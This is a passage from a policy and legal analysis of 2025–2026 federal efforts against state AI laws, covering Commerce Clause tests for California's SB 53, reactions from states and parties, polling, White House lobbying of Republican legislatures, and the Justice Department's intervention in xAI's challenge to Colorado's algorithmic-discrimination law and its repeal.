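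Bell proposes keeping these suits out of court through the political question doctrine, under which courts decline to decide matters that the Constitution assigns to another branch. He concedes that the choice is odd. The doctrine normally bars a question no matter who raises it, but judges already decide *Pike* claims when companies bring them. A judge who shared Bell's concern could more simply hold that the United States has no cause of action until Congress creates one.

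History partly supports Bell, who believes that the executive branch has rarely if ever brought such a suit. But it has supported suits brought by others. In *Ross*, a lawyer from the Biden administration's Justice Department argued in support of the pork producers as a friend of the court.

Joining a company's lawsuit avoids much of this, because the company brings its own injury and cause of action. Under *Town of Chester v. Laroe Estates* (2017), a party that intervenes as of right must prove its own standing only if it seeks relief that the original plaintiff does not. The department has a stronger basis for intervening in equal protection cases, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 expressly allows it to do so. This may help explain why the department pleaded equal protection in Colorado while xAI pleaded interstate commerce. The statute would not have covered a *Pike* claim by the department.

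### California's SB 53, test by test

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, with the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Bullock thought the law would "probably" become a target, even though Trump had removed a passage attacking it from the final order.

The department would almost certainly lose a claim that California's law discriminates against out-of-state companies. The law classifies companies by computing power and revenue, not location. Much of the burden falls on the state's own businesses, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters there, so it is unlikely that the legislature was trying to protect local industry.

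**The *Pike* test.** The department would first have to show a substantial burden on interstate commerce. It could point to the cost of writing and updating a safety framework, the risk of revealing useful information to rivals, and the shorter reporting deadline in New York's similar law. These burdens are real but small for companies of this size. Bullock describes the law as "light-touch" because frontier developers already publish such safety protocols. New York's deadline adds a duty but does not conflict with California's, whereas in *Bibb* no single type of mudguard was legal in every state.

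If a judge found a substantial burden, California would argue that the law helps prevent mass deaths and billion-dollar damage. The department's best response would be that publishing documents does little to prevent either. That is a fair criticism, and some people who worry about AI risk would agree with it. But the law fails the test only if the burden is *clearly* excessive. Because the costs are modest, a judge would have to be very sure that the documents are nearly useless to conclude that the costs exceed the benefits.

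**Effects outside the state.** Under *Ross*, the general complaint that California is setting policy for the nation fails, but a narrower argument survives. The law's definition of a frontier developer does not mention California, so read literally, it could apply to a company that trains a model in Texas and offers it to nobody in California. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Court struck down an Illinois law that let state officials review corporate takeovers even when the whole transaction took place elsewhere. Four justices thought this reach alone made the law invalid, and in *Ross*, Gorsuch distinguished their opinion without rejecting it.

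A developer with no California business could make that argument about SB 53, but few companies would spend the money to train a frontier model and then avoid the most populous state. A court could protect such a developer without striking down the law, by holding that SB 53 does not apply to anyone without a connection to California.

No federal statute expressly preempts SB 53, and Congress has not occupied the field of frontier safety. A developer can obey SB 53 and every federal law at once. The FTC theory does not fit either, because SB 53 does not regulate a model's answers. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is close to what the FTC itself polices. A valid federal disclosure standard could change this result, but none exists yet.

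**The right to sue.** No company is known to have challenged SB 53, so the department has no case to join. The equal protection statute would not help anyway, because SB 53 does not classify people by race, sex or religion. The United States would have to sue California in its own name. For a Commerce Clause claim, it would need to persuade a judge that SB 53's paperwork requirements injure the federal government and that the government may sue over them without a statute. A compelled-speech claim, the more plausible challenge to SB 53, would raise the same problem, since the speech rights belong to the developers.

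## How states, parties and companies reacted

State officials questioned Trump's authority as soon as he signed the December order. Brianna Titone, a Democratic sponsor of Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, called the order "just a bunch of hot air" in Stateline's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump’s efforts to stop them* (2025). But legislators in several other states later shelved or narrowed their AI bills. Those who gave a reason usually cited federal broadband money or a call from the White House, and rarely the prospect of a lawsuit.

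### The case for one national rule

Trump presented the order mainly as a way to stay ahead of China. "There must be only One Rulebook", he posted on December 8, as quoted by LexisNexis (2025). At the signing, he said that if companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states, you could forget it", Broadband Breakfast reported. That exaggerates what states were asking for. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's law require documents, reports or precautions, but none makes companies get state approval before releasing a model.

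David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, wrote that the order would equip federal officials to fight the most burdensome state rules, according to CBS News. Technology trade groups, which had lobbied for the order, welcomed it. Amy Bos of NetChoice told Stateline that it would help replace "bureaucratic red tape" with a unified federal policy. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association argued that a national approach was also better for defense and cybersecurity.

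Senator Ted Cruz stood beside Trump at the signing. Senator Marsha Blackburn had helped defeat the moratorium in July 2025, but she welcomed the legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026. In a statement quoted by Shivaram (2026), she said it gave Congress "a roadmap for crafting legislation".

Supporters offered few numbers on the cost of compliance. TechNet, a technology trade group, told voters in its November 2025 *National Tracking Poll* that states had considered "over 1,000" AI bills that year. Most bills never become law. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) that states enacted 159 AI laws in 2025. Many of those laws cost companies nothing. Most state AI laws set up study committees, guide school curricula or otherwise place no mandates on companies,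 according to *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

The start-up lobby group Engine made a more concrete case in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026, chatbots, kids, and high-risk* (2026), pointing out that state chatbot laws can cover tutoring apps, translators and customer-service tools, and that rules on disclosure, age checks and liability vary between states. A small company could plausibly struggle to comply. This is a better argument than the usual complaint about SB 53, which mainly affects large companies.

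Critics also disputed the argument about China. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that has strongly supported Trump, noted that Sacks had pushed to loosen export controls on Nvidia's chips. "So they want it both ways", he said in KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a foreign-policy think tank, objected in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* that Trump was using the order to attack state laws well before a durable federal framework was in place.

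### Opposition in both parties

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected on constitutional grounds, saying that "an executive order can't block the states" but that Congress could (Costeines, 2025, *DeSantis Moves Forward with AI Protection Plans Despite Executive Order*). Utah's Spencer Cox, also a Republican, was willing to leave the race with China to the federal government. But he told a conference in February that "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state", he would get involved, and that the Supreme Court would back him.

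State officials also organized four large letters:

- **To Congress, late 2025.** 280 state lawmakers from both parties opposed federal legislation that would curtail state AI laws. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat, wrote it.
- **To Congress, November 25, 2025.** 36 attorneys general, including those of three territories and the District of Columbia, opposed a moratorium, according to National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*.
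- **To the Federal Communications Commission, December 17, 2025.** 23 attorneys general argued that the agency had no authority to preempt state AI laws. Data Privacy + Security Insider lists the signers.
- **To Trump, March 3, 2026.** 51 Republican state lawmakers from 22 states asked the White House to stop pressing states to drop AI bills. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter.

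The Republican attorneys general of Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Ohio and South Carolina signed the November letter but not the December one. Only two Republicans, the attorneys general of Tennessee and Utah, signed both. Trump's order may have made the other seven more cautious, but the second letter also dealt with a narrower question about one agency's powers. Democrats in New York and Michigan did not sign it either.

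The 51 Republican lawmakers asked Trump to stop trying to block state AI laws, among them laws that Republican-led states had put forward, and called state authority a principle that "conservatives have long defended". They presented themselves as his allies, praising his AI Action Plan and offering to help make state rules consistent. Thirteen were from Ohio. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill had prompted the letter, did not sign it.

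Democrats in Congress attacked the order more directly. Six days after Trump signed it, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to deny it federal funding and called the order an "illegal power grab". Virginia's Mark Warner, who helped draft the broadband program that Trump was using as leverage, called the funding threat a "gross overreach of federal power", according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026).

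Democratic governors took different positions. New York's Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Colorado's Jared Polis had supported the proposed moratorium in May 2025, even though he had signed the law Trump later singled out. In Virginia, a spokesperson for Abigail Spanberger said her office was working with legislators on AI bills that accounted for the risk to federal broadband money.

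### Where AI developers stood

AI companies disagreed more about how to deal with states until a national standard existed than about whether they wanted one. Microsoft and Meta had made the 2025 moratorium a priority. xAI sued California over its training-data law, while OpenAI and Anthropic supported New York's RAISE Act.

In November 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft also joined a state "AI Task Force" unconnected to the Justice Department's. Utah's Republican attorney general, Derek Brown, and North Carolina's Democratic one, Jeff Jackson, lead it with the companies. Its members are to develop "basic safeguards" for developers, especially to protect young people, according to Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025). Microsoft was therefore working with the officials who enforce state AI laws while it wanted Congress to stop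 that enforcement. The two positions may be consistent, since a company might prefer one set of negotiated safeguards to dozens of statutes.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, published a nine-part proposal for federal legislation soon after the order. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes it as one of several competing plans, alongside a much broader bill from Blackburn.

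### What the polls found

Both sides claimed public support. TechNet reported that three-quarters of voters wanted a single national policy, while the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* reported that opponents of preemption outnumbered supporters three to one. Two organizations with less at stake also ran surveys, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and RMG Research (2026).

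| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, by Morning Consult | 1,978 registered voters, November 22–24, 2025 | Prefer "a single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own"? | National 71%, states 29% |
| Institute for Family Studies, by YouGov | 1,000 voters, November 2025 | Support or oppose adding to a military spending bill a provision that "would block states from regulating artificial intelligence"? | Oppose 57%, support 19%, unsure 24% |
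| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adults, February 17–March 20, 2026 | Should the federal government or state governments "take the lead on regulating" AI? | Federal 52%, states 15%, unsure 33% |
| RMG Research | 1,000 registered voters, March 9–10, 2026 | Which is the bigger risk: limited regulation of AI companies, or strict rules that might let countries like China lead? | Limited regulation 43%, strict rules 33%, unsure 23% |

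The first two results are compatible, because a voter can want one national policy and still object to blocking state laws when no such policy exists. Each sponsor also chose wording that helped its side. TechNet offered no "unsure" option, and support for a national policy rose to 75% when it asked again after a long series of statements about China, start-ups and security. The Institute for Family Studies tied preemption to a military spending bill, and some people might dislike the bill itself.

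Annenberg's poll is the most reliable of the four on who should regulate, because it used a probability-based panel and a plain question. Its results support the administration's preference for federal leadership, but not for light regulation. In the poll, 65% of respondents, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. None of the four polls' questions on who should regulate mentioned suing states or withholding money from them, so the answers are weak evidence of what people think of the task force.

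In a larger survey of almost 6,200 people, Toscano and Stone found that 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home. In an experiment, they also told each respondent about a hypothetical Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position on AI. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the states Trump had won by the largest margins, even among Republican-leaning voters, but not in swing states or Democratic ones. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor at predicting what would change their vote, but the result may help explain why some Republican legislators were willing to resist Trump on this issue.

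### White House pressure on Republican states

White House officials began contacting legislators within weeks of the order. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by PYMNTS, by spring they had lobbied in at least six Republican-led states: Florida, Utah, Nebraska, Missouri, Tennessee and Louisiana. The public evidence that the lobbying changed a bill is much stronger in some of those states than in others.

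Tennessee is the clearest case because the bill's sponsor described what happened. Ken Yager, a Republican state senator, introduced a bill covering both frontier models and chatbots and promoted it at a hearing on March 24. On April 7, he told another committee that the White House had phoned that morning and that "this bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 9 that he said the bill would now regulate "only chatbots". Nebraska legislators narrowed a similar bill by Republican Tanya Storer in the same way. Axios' sources said White House officials had pressed for changes there too, but Storer did not comment.

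In **Utah**, Fiefia's HB 286 would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, report incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. A House committee had approved it unanimously. On February 12, the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the bill "unfixable" and gives no legal argument.

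HB 286 never received a House vote. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, which supported the bill, blamed the memo. But KUER reported that the bill had been stalled since the beginning of February, before the memo was sent. Federal pressure could still have caused the delay, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on February 15 that White House officials had spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. Mike Schultz, the Republican House speaker, said he understood the administration's concerns about state rules touching national security.

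ParentsRISE!, a group of parents whose children were harmed online, asked Utah's leaders to revive the bill, which it called "the bare minimum". The group complained in its letter that "unelected officials in DC" had offered neither objections nor amendments (quoted in Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). Fiefia was more conciliatory and described the memo as the start of a "future partnership".

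The case for deterrence is weaker in **Florida**. DeSantis wanted an "AI Bill of Rights" that included parental controls on chatbots, and the state Senate passed it in March and again in a special session in late April. House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it to a vote either time. White House officials had contacted Perez about the bill, but he already opposed it, a source close to the House leadership told The Daily Signal. Perez said AI was a federal matter. His decision shows deference to Trump more than fear of him. Free-market groups praised him for it, including the Taxpayers Protection Alliance in *Profile in Courage* (2026).

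In Missouri, Republican Joe Nicola proposed making owners and operators liable for harm caused by their AI systems. Two fellow Republicans delayed the bill on the Senate floor because they feared losing broadband money. Nicola then called Alex Meyer, the White House director of intergovernmental affairs, who told him that the bill was too broad and some penalties were "a bit steep". By April, Nicola was writing an 11th version, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. He was willing to soften it for developers, but said the funding threat "makes me want to push back even harder". The amount of money involved is unclear. Mitchell reports almost $90 million, while MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports $900 million.

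**Louisiana** lawmakers shelved several AI bills around the time the White House was in contact with them, according to Pluribus News' *White House ramps up pressure on states eyeing AI regulations*. The timing alone does not show that the contact was the reason.

The White House denied that it was attacking child-safety laws. An official told The Daily Signal that it supported AI regulation to protect minors and that any reporting otherwise was "fatally flawed". The White House's treatment of Tennessee and Nebraska partly supports this, since legislators there kept their chatbot provisions. The administration seems to have objected mainly to state rules for frontier developers, even when a bill combined them with protections for children.

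Outside AI safety groups were involved as well as federal officials. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that Encode AI and the Secure AI Project had registered lobbyists in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee before legislators introduced these bills, and that Encode AI gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign. The groups' involvement helps explain why the three bills were so similar, but it does not show that the sponsors were insincere. Fiefia continued to defend his bill after it failed.

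### Virginia and the broadband money

Virginia offers the best evidence that the order itself affected legislation, because a committee chair there formally took it into account. Cliff Hayes, a Democrat who leads the House of Delegates' technology committee, set three tests for AI bills in 2026. A bill could not conflict with the state's data-protection law, add a cost the budget did not cover, or endanger federal broadband funding.

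Hayes's committee postponed several bills until 2027. Two would have restricted chatbots that encourage self-harm, and another would have made health insurers disclose how they use AI to handle claims. Most legislators whose AI bills failed cited Trump's order and the risk to broadband money, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026). Hayes also turned his own bill on certifying trusted AI providers into a study.

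Michelle Maldonado, who sponsored one of the chatbot bills, had expected the bill to be safe because the order listed child safety as an exception. She became less sure after the White House opposed Utah's bill. Her doubts were reasonable, since the exception did not bind the task force or protect a state's funding.

Hayes probably overstated the risk. In February, he put the threatened money at more than $800 million, roughly what Virginia expected to have left after building its networks. By May, he was putting it at $1.48 billion, according to Radio IQ's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026). That is about the state's entire allocation, but the order threatened only the leftover money. The Commerce Department had also not yet said which kinds of laws it considered onerous, so Hayes was guessing which bills would put the money at risk.

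He had other reasons for delay too, telling VPM News that many of the bills were premature and not "sound structurally in terms of technology". Saddam Salim, the Democratic senator behind the insurance bill, said in February that the funding concerns were real. A few months later he told Cardinal News that colleagues were using the order as a "smoke screen" for moving slowly, and that he didn't believe his bill would have cost the state anything. The order gave Virginia's legislators a reason to wait, but some might have waited anyway.

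### What legislatures passed in 2026

States kept passing AI laws after the order. By July 1, 2026, they had enacted 109, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, according to Brennen. The number of states passing such laws fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Ten of the 21 states that had passed none were still in session.

Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they could account for up to four states in the ten-state drop.

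If federal pressure explained the rest, Republican-led states or those with the most broadband money at risk should have been the least active. Brennen found little sign of either pattern. AI laws had been enacted in 61% of states where Republicans controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers, and in 69% of states where Democrats did. States with AI laws had less broadband money on average than the others, $742 million against $921 million, but that gap depends on California, which has a very large grant and was expected to pass AI laws later in the year. Counting California among the states with laws reverses the comparison, to $874 million against $780 million.

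The effect is easier to see in the content of the laws. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots and similar products in the first half of 2026, eight of them in Republican-controlled states. Only California and New York had passed such laws in 2025. Brennen suggests that legislators may have moved toward subjects that Trump had listed as exceptions, though he thinks child safety would have attracted attention anyway. Broad rules on algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared, most notably in Colorado, where the governor had also pressed for a weaker law.

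State bills on frontier models are the ones whose outcome the White House most plausibly changed. After the bills in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska failed or were narrowed, only Illinois was close to joining California and New York with a full frontier safety law. Its bill went further than their laws by requiring independent audits, and it passed almost unanimously, with Republican support. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) quotes the sponsor, Democrat Mary Edly-Allen, as saying "we're pretty independent" when asked about Trump's threat. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections from the California and New York model.

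The frontier bills the administration opposed would have applied to a few very large companies, under rules mostly copied from California. The chatbot laws it tolerated differ more from state to state and can apply to small companies, so they add to the patchwork of state rules that Engine says start-ups will struggle with.

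## Colorado: the first intervention, April 2026 and after

The Justice Department first went to court against a state AI law on April 24, 2026, when it joined xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, SB24-205. Colorado repealed the law twenty days later, before it had taken effect. No judge has ruled on the department's argument, and the lawsuit is still open.

### What SB24-205 required

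Governor Jared Polis signed SB24-205 on May 17, 2024. The law covered "high-risk" AI systems, defined as those that made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or were a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected whether, or on what terms, a person could get education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

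The law divided responsibility between developers, who build or substantially modify such a system, and deployers, who use it. A company that sells résumé-screening software is a developer, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

The law defined this as any "unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors an individual or group" because of race, sex, age, disability, religion or another protected trait. Differential treatment means treating people differently because of the trait. Differential impact means that a rule that doesn't mention the trait still harms one group more than others. For example, a minimum height for police officers excludes more women than men.

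The definition exempted any system used solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

Other duties were mainly about documents and notices:

- **Developers** had to tell deployers what kinds of data they had trained the system on, what risks of discrimination they foresaw and how they had tested for them. They also had to publish a summary of how they managed those risks. If they learned that a system had probably caused discrimination, they had 90 days to tell the state attorney general and known deployers.
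- **Deployers** had to run a risk-management program, assess each system's impact every year, and tell people when AI was a substantial factor in a decision about them. After an unfavorable decision, they had to give the person their reasons and a chance to correct wrong data and appeal.

The law would have presumed that a company that met these requirements had used reasonable care. Only the attorney general could enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but in an August 2025 special session legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026.

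### xAI's six claims

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in the federal court in Denver on April 9, 2026. It asked the court to stop him from enforcing the law against xAI, not against everyone. Its 75-page filing, xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), contains six claims.

xAI first had to show that the law applied to its chatbot, Grok, a general-purpose system and not a hiring or lending tool. Its consumer terms forbid using Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about others, but its business terms contain no express ban. xAI says that businesses in health care, legal services and finance already use Grok to help make important decisions. Its case therefore depends mostly on its business customers.

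xAI argues that the First Amendment protects its choices about how Grok answers, and that reducing the risk of algorithmic discrimination would require it to redesign or retrain the model to reflect Colorado's views on fairness. It also calls the law too broad. If a judge had AI list clerkship applicants' law schools and grades in a spreadsheet, the list would be content used as a basis for hiring, even though the AI had not evaluated anyone. The spreadsheet is a good example of loose drafting. The speech argument is more persuasive for Grok's answers to questions about race than for a score that ranks loan applicants, which is hard to describe as an opinion.

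**Compelled disclosure.** In its second claim, xAI argues that the required documents do not qualify for the lenient test for plain facts, because researchers disagree about what counts as bias in AI and how to measure it. The argument is serious because a developer can't summarize its risks of discrimination without choosing a definition. A month earlier, however, a federal judge in California had refused xAI's request to block that state's training-data law as compelled speech.

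**Conduct in other states.** Third, xAI claims that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders. It gives the example of a Colorado resident who visits a clinic in another state, where staff use Grok in a medical decision. xAI could be liable in Colorado even though the clinic, the decision and the company were all elsewhere. The law's wording seems to allow this. But the law applied only to developers doing business in Colorado, and xAI acknowledges having customers there. This weakens xAI's comparison with state laws that reach companies with no connection to the state.

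**Burden on interstate commerce.** xAI argues in its fourth claim that the cost of changing Grok nationwide clearly exceeds any benefit to Colorado. The company notes that the legislature made no findings that AI was causing discrimination, and that older civil rights laws already covered the same decisions. Both points could lead a court to see less benefit in the law, but xAI does not estimate the cost of retraining.

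xAI's fifth claim is that the law is too vague for companies to know how to comply. The company asks how far back "historical discrimination" goes, and whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century. It makes the same complaint about "reasonable care", which is less convincing, since juries apply that standard in ordinary negligence cases. Weiser also had the power to clarify the terms through rules but had not yet done so.

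The last claim is an equal protection challenge to the diversity exemption. xAI says that under the law it could either keep Grok "maximally truth-seeking" and risk penalties, or build a system to increase diversity and escape liability. This overstates the exemption, which covered a system only if its sole purpose was to widen a pool of people. A general-purpose chatbot could hardly have qualified, whatever political views it expressed.

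### How the Justice Department joined

The equal protection claim takes up only the last few pages of xAI's argument, but it allowed the federal government to join the case as of right under the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The acting attorney general certified, as the act requires, that the case was of general public importance, and the department filed its motion 15 days after xAI sued.

Colorado did not oppose the motion, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. His order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, treats the right to intervene as unconditional once the attorney general has signed the certificate, so the department did not have to show that the law injured the United States. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, this was the department's first intervention in a case over state AI regulation.

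The department filed its own complaint and left xAI's speech, commerce and vagueness claims to the company. The department made two equal protection arguments, which Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) summarizes as "compelled discrimination" and "authorized discrimination".

### Step one: the law compels discrimination

The department's first argument starts from the word "impact" in the definition of algorithmic discrimination. It runs roughly as follows:

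1. A company can be liable when its AI produces unequal results, even if nobody intended them.
2. Nearly every system produces some disparity between groups, and the company has to assess its risk before any court has decided whether the disparity is unlawful.
3. The safest response is to adjust the system until the disparity disappears. In the department's words, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".
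4. Jobs and university places are limited, so raising one group's share lowers another's.
5. The company has then discriminated intentionally by race or sex, and the state made it do so.

If a court accepted all five steps, it would apply strict scrutiny to any pressure to discriminate by race, and Colorado would probably lose.

Polis had expressed a related worry in a signing statement that xAI quotes. He wrote that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, while this one regulated results "regardless of intent". He criticized the policy but did not call the law unconstitutional. Even so, Colorado's lawyers would have had to explain his statement.

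Colorado never responded to the department's argument in court. Its answer to xAI's complaint was due on June 12, but the judge suspended the deadline before then, and Weiser's office declined to comment to Axios. We can still infer the state's most likely defense from the law.

Colorado's definition covered only treatment or impact that was already "unlawful", so a disparity alone would not have met it. Federal employment law, for example, allows a hiring test that rejects more women than men if the test is job-related and necessary and no equally good alternative would have a smaller effect.

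The Supreme Court has come close to ruling on this point. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), it allowed people to sue over unintended discriminatory effects in housing, but the majority warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity might raise serious constitutional questions. The department seems to have had that warning in mind when it wrote its complaint, which accuses Colorado of imposing liability on "statistics alone". If "unlawful" has its ordinary meaning, Colorado did not impose liability on that basis.

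The department's better reply is that companies have to act under uncertainty. A deployer that sees a disparity must decide what to do "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness", and a cautious one may overcorrect. But every large employer in the country already faces the same uncertainty under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, so the argument would threaten a federal statute as well as Colorado's. Some conservatives would welcome that. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court would eventually have to decide whether such laws are compatible with equal protection.

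*Ricci* is also the department's most useful Supreme Court precedent. New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black ones and the city feared a lawsuit. The Court held that the city had discriminated, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. But the Court relied on Title VII and did not decide the constitutional question.

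Richard Primus, a constitutional scholar at the University of Michigan, considered different readings of *Ricci* in *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010). On the broadest reading, laws against unintended discriminatory effects are constitutionally suspect. On a narrower one, the city erred by taking a chance at promotion away from identifiable people who had already passed the exam. The narrower reading would help Colorado, because a developer who fixes a hiring tool before anyone applies takes nothing from any identifiable person.

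The department's argument that reducing a disparity means discriminating by race is also weaker than the department suggests. A developer might find that a tool penalizes gaps in employment, which are more common among women, and that the gaps don't predict job performance. Removing the penalty would reduce the disparity and make the tool more accurate, without treating any applicant differently by sex. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim of Washington University in St. Louis argues that many such corrections are not discrimination, even when the developer is thinking about race. Other corrections, such as setting a lower passing score for one group, are harder to defend. SB24-205 neither required nor ruled out lower passing scores.

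Primus and Kim both wrote before the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), and neither was writing about Colorado's law. Judges are probably more receptive to the department's theory now. *Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod v. FCC* (1998) also supports the theory. In that case, a federal appeals court applied strict scrutiny to rules that pressured radio stations to hire by race but did not require it. The decision does not bind courts in Colorado, and the radio rules compared a station's staff with the local population, which SB24-205 did not do.

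The first argument seems plausible, but it probably would not have succeeded against the law as written, especially before any company had tried to comply with it.

### Step two: the exemption permits discrimination

The department's second argument is that Colorado told companies not to treat people differently by race or sex, but exempted systems that do so to increase diversity. A state needs a very strong justification to approve racial preferences, and the department says Colorado's legislature gave none.

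Colorado had two possible answers. First, the exemption only put certain systems outside SB24-205 and did not make any discrimination legal. An employer that rejected white applicants to increase diversity would still have violated Title VII and state civil rights law. Second, a state does not normally violate the Constitution by leaving some private conduct out of a new statute.

The exemption was also narrower than its critics implied. It covered widening a pool, for instance by advertising a job to people who rarely apply, but not choosing whom to hire from it. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about such outreach. In *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), one court held that an employer's efforts to recruit women and minority applicants were not discrimination. In *MD/DC/DE Broadcasters Association v. FCC* (2001), another court applied strict scrutiny to a federal rule that pressed broadcasters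 to recruit minority applicants.

The department could have responded by citing *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967). California voters had amended the state constitution to protect owners who refused to sell or rent to people because of their race. The Supreme Court struck the amendment down, reasoning that the state had encouraged private discrimination even though it required none. An express exemption for preferences that "redress historical discrimination" might also look like encouragement.

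The department's second argument is the stronger one, but it would have achieved less. Courts usually try to remove an invalid clause and keep the rest of a statute. Removing the exemption would have left companies with the same duties and one fewer defense, which was not what xAI wanted. The department needed its first argument to defeat the whole law.

### Whose work was it?

The Justice Department (2026) did not mention the AI Litigation Task Force in its announcement. It quoted Harmeet Dhillon, head of the Civil Rights Division, who accused states like Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] ideology". It also quoted Brett Shumate, head of the Civil Division, who repeated the December 2025 order's complaint that Colorado's law forces models to produce false results.

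Some of the evidence suggests that the task force was not behind the case. The claim, the statute used to intervene and the first official quoted all came from the field of the Civil Rights Division, which Bondi had not named to the task force. The complaint also omits interstate commerce, the first ground in Bondi's memo. The division could have brought the case as part of the administration's wider campaign against DEI programs and liability for unintended discrimination.

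Other evidence is consistent with the task force's involvement. Shumate's division was a member, the December order had singled out the Colorado law, and Barnes & Thornburg notes that the complaint cites the administration's AI policy. The memo's catch-all ground also covered equal protection claims.

The department did not immediately respond when Axios asked whether the case was task force work. The Civil Rights and Civil Divisions probably did the legal work, whether or not the task force chose the case. The same senior official oversaw both divisions and was the task force's vice chair, so the distinction may have mattered little inside the department. But the public record does not support crediting the task force with the intervention.

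### The agreement to pause

On the day the department intervened, all three parties asked the court to pause the case. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. His order, in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, set three main terms:

- Weiser may not investigate or penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.
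- xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules under SB24-205 or a law replacing it.
- All other deadlines wait until the court has ruled on the request.

The first term also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session. Under it, Colorado can't later penalize a company for what it did during the pause.

The order does not say which companies it protects. Read literally, it stops Weiser from enforcing the law against anyone, but Jenner & Block describes the agreement as a promise not to enforce it against xAI, which would match the relief xAI had requested. The judge found that the pause would save the parties money and harm nobody else. He did not consider whether the law was constitutional, so the pause was not a victory for the department's argument.

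### Repeal and replacement

Polis signed the replacement, SB26-189, on May 14, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirmed that the 2024 law would therefore never take effect. Sequeira reported that federal officials still cited the repealed law in a July 2026 proposal.

The new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. It still regulates decisions about people but deals mainly with what companies must tell them. The table compares the two laws, based on the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

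| | SB24-205 | SB26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the technology | Any content it produces serves as a basis for the decision | Its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| Types of decision | Eight | Seven; legal services are no longer included |
| Preventing algorithmic discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No such duty |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | No |
| Developers | Inform deployers, publish a risk summary, report discrimination to the state | Inform deployers about uses, data, limits and updates |
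| Deployers | Risk program, annual impact assessments, notices and explanations | Notices, and an explanation within 30 days of an unfavorable decision |
| Rights after an unfavorable decision | Correct data and appeal | Correct data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person review the decision |

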